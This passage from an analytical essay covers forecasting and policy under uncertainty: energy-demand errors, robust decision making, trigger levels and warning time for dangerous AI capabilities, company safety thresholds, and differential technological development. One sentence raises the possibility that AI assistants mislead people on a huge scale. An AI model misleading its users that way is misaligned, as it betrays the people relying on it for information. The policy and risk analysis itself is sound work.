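In all four policy cases, people imagined one thing changing and assumed everything else would stay the same. Utilities planned for more demand at the old price, and the IEA assumed policies would stay fixed while solar panels got cheaper. Hinton imagined better software reading scans in hospitals that otherwise worked as before. The European Commission expected new uses for AI but not a product that could be used for almost anything.

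Forecasters assumed that factors such as price would stay fixed, but these factors respond to the change being forecast. Suppose electricity use would grow by 5 percent a year at a constant price, which adds 63 percent in ten years. If paying for new plants doubles the price, and each doubling eventually cuts use by 29 percent, then use grows by only 15 percent in ten years, or 1.4 percent a year. A forecaster who measured the original trend correctly but assumed a constant price would recommend far too many plants.

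Institutions also respond to technological change. *Making Sense of Rapid Technological Change* (2017), from the American defense think tank CNAS, calls it one of the biggest pitfalls to assume that political, economic and social institutions will stay as they are today.

To solve this problem, forecasters have to choose the few responses large enough to change the decision, such as the price of electricity in the 1970s. Including every response they can think of wouldn't work, because each extra detail makes the whole story less likely, as the Istanbul experiment illustrates.

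### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A policy can turn out badly even if it was reasonable when people chose it. Suppose an unnecessary power plant would cost a region $2 billion and a power shortage would cost it $6 billion. Building the plant is the better choice if the chance of a shortage is above 25 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, the region should build the plant, even though there is a 70 percent chance it won't need it.

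By this standard, the Supply System's decision in 1974 to plan plants 4 and 5 is fairly easy to defend. Electricity use had grown rapidly for decades, utilities across the country expected the growth to continue, and the region could not build a plant quickly if shortages appeared.

The contracts of July 1976 are harder to defend. Forecasters had already lowered their predictions twice, one of the earlier plants was well over budget, and both Seattle's study and Bonneville's consultant had found cheaper alternatives. Yet the utilities promised to pay even if the plants never produced electricity. Within a month the Supply System raised its cost estimate by $540 million.

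The March 1981 bond sale was worse. In November 1980 the Supply System's staff had estimated that its five projects would cost $4.4 billion more than the budget. Management rejected the estimate and did not disclose it to investors. The sale documents also relied on the 1980 demand forecast, although the regional committee had much lower figures by then. The SEC's staff found no proof that the Supply System had seen those figures, but noted that its engineering consultant could have obtained them.

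Hinton's advice was poor for a different reason. If hospitals trained too many radiologists, some could move to other medical work, but a shortage would take years to fix. Even someone who thought AI would probably replace radiologists had good reason to keep training them until it did.

### When simple extrapolation works better

Extending a trend is often still the best way to make a forecast. *Simple Versus Complex Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed studies that compared simple methods with complicated ones. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complicated methods increased the error by an average of 27 percent. Armstrong had argued for simple methods for decades, so he wasn't a neutral reviewer. But the result fits the tests of energy cost forecasts described earlier, in which extrapolation did better than expert judgment.

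The history of electricity also includes an extrapolation that worked at first. In the 1950s the United Nations assumed that world electricity use would reach 5,000 terawatt-hours by 1975 and 19,000 by 2000. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that the first figure was 7 percent too low and the second almost 49 percent too high. Anyone who rejected the trend in the 1950s because growth of 7 percent a year couldn't last would have been wrong for about twenty years.

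Some quantities are also steadier than others. A review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that the IEA's projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but far too low for solar. Total demand depends on billions of people and machines that change slowly, whereas a young industry can double within a few years.

People who have learned to distrust a trend can overcorrect. NERC, the American utilities' forecasting body, later admitted that it had substantially underestimated demand, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*. It was then predicting growth of 1.9 percent a year, well below the rate of the previous ten years.

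### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

A forecast can become more likely to come true if it leads people to prepare for the same future. From 1992 the American semiconductor industry published a roadmap of the chips it expected to make over the next 15 years, and companies in Europe and Asia joined in the late 1990s. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, measuring tools and factories at about the same time, and a company that has its part ready years before the others earns nothing from it.

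Suppose two suppliers must each spend $1 billion on a new generation of equipment, and each earns $3 billion if both are ready but nothing if only one is. A supplier who thinks the other will be ready with probability p expects to gain (3p − 1) billion dollars, so it should invest if p is above one third. A forecast that both will be ready therefore comes true if both suppliers believe it and invest, and fails if neither does, even though the technology is the same in both cases.

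The roadmap probably helped to maintain Moore's law, but it can't have created it, because chips had been improving at a similar pace for more than 25 years before the first edition. Belief in Moore's law also wasn't enough to sustain it, since the industry had to keep hiring more researchers. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) describes semiconductors as an exception to the uneven progress of most technologies, and says their steady fall in cost is ending or may already have ended.

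The Supply System also tried to influence outcomes with its forecasts. It kept its budgets "tight but attainable" because its managers feared that higher cost estimates would become self-fulfilling. Costs rose anyway. Chip suppliers who met the roadmap's dates could expect customers to be ready for their products, but a low budget did nothing to prevent strikes, accidents, design changes or higher interest rates.

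## How can policy be made when the order is uncertain?

Governments and companies often have to prepare before anyone knows which of two capabilities will arrive first. A forecast of the order helps them only if it could change what they do.

Suppose a government expects two new threats: AI that can break into hospital computers (A) and a cheap way to make a dangerous virus (B). It can spend its money on computer security or vaccine factories, or split it between them. The table gives made-up losses in billions of dollars.

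| Choice | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for A | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare for B | 8 | 0 |
| Hedge | 3 | 3 |

If p is the chance that A comes first, preparing for A has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and preparing for B has an expected loss of 8p. The hedge has a loss of 3 whichever comes first. Preparing for A is therefore best if p is above 70 percent, preparing for B is best if p is below 37.5 percent, and the hedge is best in between.

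A government that puts the probability of A at 55 percent should hedge. If a panel of experts persuades it to raise that to 65 percent, it should still hedge, so the panel's forecast has no value. A more informative study might move the probability to 80 or 30 percent, with equal chances. At 80 percent the government would prepare for A and expect to lose $2 billion, and at 30 percent it would prepare for B and expect to lose $2.4 billion. Its expected loss would average $2.2 billion, compared with $3 billion from hedging, so the study is worth up to $0.8 billion.

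Without the hedge, the government would switch from preparing for B to preparing for A at about 56 percent, so the rise from 55 to 65 percent would change its decision. Forecasts of the order are therefore most useful when policymakers cannot hedge.

Studies also have to be ready in time for the decisions they are meant to inform. Seattle's energy study came out before the city had to decide on nuclear plants 4 and 5, but Bonneville released its consultant's report only after 88 other utilities had signed on to the plants.

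### Plans that work in many futures

The calculation above needs a value for p, and people often can't agree on one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this deep uncertainty. It exists when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how good or bad each outcome would be. Their method, robust decision making, is to look for a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best plan for the most likely one.

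One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. In the table, the best plan for each future loses 0, so each loss is also a regret. The largest possible regret is 10 for preparing for A, 8 for preparing for B and 3 for the hedge. Someone who won't assign probabilities to the possible orders could choose the hedge because its largest possible regret is the smallest.

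Real decisions involve far more than two futures. Lempert and colleagues sort the information into policy levers (what decision makers can do), uncertainties (what they can't control), measures (how people judge the results) and relationships (how levers and uncertainties produce results). They demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century:

1. They listed the levers, uncertainties, measures and relationships with a group of RAND experts, who stood in for the people with a stake in the decision.
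2. A computer model called Wonderland generated a large set of scenarios. Each combined one guess about how the world works with one strategy.
3. They mapped how fixed strategies, from "Stay the Course" to "Crash Effort", performed at different rates of economic growth and at different rates of decoupling growth from pollution. No fixed strategy was robust.
4. They then tried strategies that set a ten-year environmental milestone and adjusted policy every year to reach it. After searching for futures in which these did badly, they added a limit on cost.
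5. They asked the experts to imagine surprises that would break with current trends, added these to the model, and tested the strategy again.
6. They described the few futures in which the strategy still failed, so that decision makers would know what they were betting against.

The final strategy did well in a wide range of futures under four sets of values. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call the cost limit a safety valve because it keeps emissions falling without letting the reductions become too expensive.

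Defense planners face a similar problem when they buy weapons years before they know which war they will fight. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) used the method to compare plans for the mix of munitions and found one that was robust over a wide range of plausible futures. This shows that the method can give a definite answer to a practical purchasing question. But the futures were simulated, so the study can't show that the plan would do better than an ordinary one in a real war.

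Bayesian decision theorists object that every choice implies probabilities, even when the method used to make it avoids them. Someone who chooses the hedge in the table is acting as if p were between 37.5 and 70 percent. If good evidence puts p at 90 percent, the hedge still costs $3 billion, while preparing for A has an expected loss of only $1 billion. Choosing the hedge despite that evidence raises the expected loss by $2 billion.

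The result can also depend on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a third future in which the hedge and preparing for A each lose 12 but preparing for B loses only 2. The largest regret for the hedge is now 10, so preparing for B minimizes the largest regret, even if the new future has a one-in-a-million chance.

Lempert and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by showing decision makers the futures in which a plan fails and letting them judge whether those futures are likely enough to matter, rather than applying such a rule mechanically. This reintroduces probability, but people have to agree about only a few specific futures, which is easier than agreeing about all of them. A plan can still pass a million tests in a model and fail because of something the model leaves out, which is a harder problem. Lempert and colleagues say their study lacked the detail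 and public participation needed to recommend an actual environmental policy.

### Triggers and warning time

Policies that adapt need a rule for when to change. A trigger is an observation that people agree in advance will lead to a response, such as a test score at which a company must add safeguards. It works only if:

warning time > response time

Warning time is the time between when the trigger is crossed and when the danger arrives. Response time includes the time it takes to measure the change, decide what to do and do it.

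For a capability that grows exponentially with doubling time D, a response that takes time R needs a trigger no higher than:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(R/D)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way when its time horizon reaches a working month, or 160 hours, and a government needs 18 months to respond. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the government should start its response when the horizon reaches about 27 hours, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the government should start at 5 hours. A government that planned for the slower pace and got the faster one would have about nine months of warning, half of what it needs.

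A planner who compares only averages will often be late. If warning time has a median of 12 months and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, a response that takes 12 months will be late half the time, while one that takes six months will be late only about 8 percent of the time.

Setting the trigger lower gives more warning but also more false alarms. One solution is to use several triggers. A low one can start cheap and reversible steps, such as drafting rules or hiring inspectors, which make the response faster if a higher trigger is crossed later.

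### Triggers for dangerous AI

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, at which a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks calls for stronger safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI first treated a model as High at launch on February 5, 2026, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level on September 1. The two decisions were about seven months apart, but because the first was precautionary, the capabilities themselves could have arrived closer together or further apart.

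The first Critical model came seven months after OpenAI announced its first High model, and a company can do a lot in that time. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. Legislation is much slower. The European Union's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which include outside assessment, begin in August 2028, four years after the AI Act became law. Those duties address other dangers, but they show how long a legal response can take. If a legislature had passed an audit law the day OpenAI announced its first High model and given companies two years to comply, the audits would have begun 17 months after the first Critical model.

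A trigger also fails if the people who set it decide not to act. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival reaches the same capability a month later. But the new policy makes Anthropic least likely to pause in a close race, when its competitors also have the least time for safety work.

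Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed government policy dramatically. They therefore warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response.

### RAND's recommendations

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations for planning under uncertainty about AGI. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report, and all three companies have an interest in AI policy.

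Three of the recommendations are about using forecasts:

- Governments should prepare for AI scenarios that are plausible and serious without waiting for agreement on their probability, as defense planners do for a war over Taiwan.
- They should set clear triggers for reconsidering their plans.
- They should ask for forecasts that depend on policy. A 20 percent chance of some event is of little use to an official who doesn't know whether a proposed law would change it.

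The other five are about getting better evidence. Funders should bring in more disciplines, such as econometrics and the history of technology, and pay independent researchers to check influential forecasting models. Organizations outside the AI companies should keep testing AI with questions that developers haven't seen. Monitoring should happen much more often than once a year, and AI companies should use a standard measure of how much of their research AI has automated.

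Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both may be close. METR most recently estimated the time horizon of the best models, including GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, at about a work week. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks around the end of the year. Anthropic's models led 26 percent of its AI research in August 2026, although leading research under supervision may not count as automating it.

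The recommended triggers are consistent with the warning against trip wires because they are meant to start a review, not an automatic response. A review lets officials consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it also delays the response. A three-month review would have taken up almost half of the seven months between OpenAI's first High and Critical models.

The report also matches different policies to different kinds of evidence.

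| Policy | When to act | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous capability | Governments need access to models before release |
| Research, training and infrastructure | All the time | Stopping and restarting wastes money |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | The programs take years to set up |

The last row is a good example of warning time. A government can wait for job losses before it pays benefits, but it needs to design the benefit system beforehand. If AI replaced many kinds of office work within a year, a government that started only after the losses appeared would be too late.

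Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against planning as if AGI will come soon. Preparing too early does little harm, because skilled evaluators and good monitoring are useful anyway, while preparing too late could be disastrous. But premature rules can favor large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and prevent research that nobody will know was lost. They therefore prefer measures that are useful on any timeline. That is sensible for hiring experts or building test laboratories, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict the training of powerful models, because restrictions could be very valuable if AGI is near and harmful if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of their measures would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines.

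### Changing the order

Policymakers can also try to change which technology arrives first. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that it is probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but it may not be enough when a single violation could be fatal, as with machines that copy themselves in the wild.

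Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, he wanted faster progress on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and slower progress on biological weapons.

Changing the relative timing of two technologies can reduce risk even if both are inevitable. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2030, a reliable defense is in wide use by 2036, and each year in between carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 11 percent. Having the defense three years earlier, or the dangerous technology three years later, would cut it to about 6 percent.

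Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, generalized the idea into an approach for governments, companies and funders. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines against engineered viruses, reduce the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less risk. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), renames the approach but makes largely the same argument.

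The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. *Differential Technology Development*, a separate chapter by their co-author Sandberg, looks at past attempts to slow technologies down. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it, or a single body can enforce the rules. The United Nations banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and the ban has largely held. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code and send it abroad.

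Sandberg thinks speeding up protection is often easier than restraining dangerous technology, partly because it doesn't need everyone to cooperate. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. By the same calculation, a protective project has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one backer if ten funders each have a 10 percent chance of supporting it.

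Encryption is an example of preparing before the danger exists. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the encryption in use today, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working on codes that it couldn't break. These have to be in wide use well before the computer arrives, because spies can record messages now and decode them later. If a secret must last ten years and replacing the old codes takes eight, the work has to start 18 years before the first such computer. If the work starts now and the computer arrives in 15 years, messages sent in the old codes during the last three years of the changeover will be readable before their ten years are up.

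### Three possible sequences of AI's effects

AI could change the economy, science, politics and its own development in many orders. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, by the research group Forethought, describes three sequences and the work that each would make most urgent. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid progress once AI automates AI research.

| Sequence | What happens | Priorities |
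|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence | Prepare to automate safety research and to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up industry and science and puts many people out of work before an intelligence explosion begins | Create legal and technical rules for AI agents, and plan for governments that can't keep up with private groups |
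| Epistemics first | People rely on AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can do large tasks alone | Find ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and prepare for more ambitious cooperation |

In the first sequence, institutions much like today's would have to deal with superintelligence. In the second, voters and politicians would already care a lot about AI, so plans that need strong political support would be more realistic. In the third, people might understand their situation far better than anyone does today, or their AI assistants might mislead them on a huge scale.

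Forethought considers the silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous and suggests making it less likely by speeding up AI that helps people reason and cooperate. It also argues for working on the earliest changes, because they are easier to predict and people in the future can work on the later ones. Forethought acknowledges that this argument is weaker if the later problems need long preparation.

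If superintelligence is the greatest danger, one reason to concentrate on it is that AI might advance too quickly for anything else to change much first. Another is that fewer people would be working on the problem in that case, so each person's work would count for more. Forethought replies that AI already seems close to transforming other parts of life, and that technology rarely advances in one enormous jump.

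Events in 2026 fit parts of more than one sequence. AI revenue was growing very quickly, as in the turbocharged economy, while METR found that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. Forethought says the changes may overlap, and is more confident that their order matters than about what the order will be. Because of this possible overlap, funding some work for each sequence is safer than assigning everyone to the most likely one.

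### Objections and replies

The best-known objection to steering technology comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science. In TU Delft's summary of his dilemma, people can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is well developed and widely used, but by then it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

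The history of stealth aircraft supports Collingridge. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and that American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. But some effects are much easier to foresee. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that physicists knew an atomic bomb would be extraordinarily destructive before anyone built one. Sandberg thinks foresight is most reliable when a technology improves in small steps, when it spreads slowly, or when the risk comes from its defining feature. Society can also add protection after control has become difficult, as it did with seat belts and airbags.

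A second problem is that many technologies can be used for both protection and attack. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives five examples whose status people dispute:

- The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack threatens mass destruction, but it also deters the first attack.
- A missile shield protects a country, but it could make that country more willing to strike first.
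- A device that connects brains to computers could help people keep up with AI, or help a government or company control them.
- Vaccines protect people, but an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease.
- Techniques for cooling the planet could reduce climate change or disrupt the monsoon that India's farmers depend on.

Bostrom's own proposal had this difficulty. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom). Nielsen points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would consider building it protective, and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger is in the news.

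Sandberg replies that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but disagree less about what makes it safer. That is probably true of better fire-resistant materials or aircraft inspections. It is less convincing for a missile shield, where the dispute is about whether it makes anyone safer. Nielsen suggests having several independent groups assess such projects regularly. Funders should also check for technology coupling, since speeding up a protective technology could also speed up a dangerous one.

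Competition is a third obstacle, because a country that slows down may fall behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology before learning to make it safer. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology if the two are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. A capable and bitterly hostile rival may not wait. An agreement to slow down is therefore hardest to reach when the danger of a reckless deployment is greatest.

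Some kinds of delay are still possible despite competition. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to replace those machines. This fits Sandberg's finding that controls work best on large equipment from a single source. A country can also speed up its own work on vaccines or computer security without its rivals' agreement.

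The final objection is that steering the order seems to require the forecasts that are in doubt. If nobody knows whether the virus or the hospital attacks will come first, it is hard to know what to speed up. Some steps do need that knowledge. Delaying A to gain time for a defense is a mistake if the defense needs the same research as A, or if B turns out to be the more urgent danger.

But much protective work is useful even if the order remains unknown. Suppose faster vaccine production cuts the government's loss from being unprepared for the virus from $10 billion to $4 billion. At a 55 percent chance that the hospital attacks come first, preparing for them now has an expected loss of $1.8 billion, compared with $3 billion for the hedge. The investment is worthwhile if it costs less than the $1.2 billion difference.
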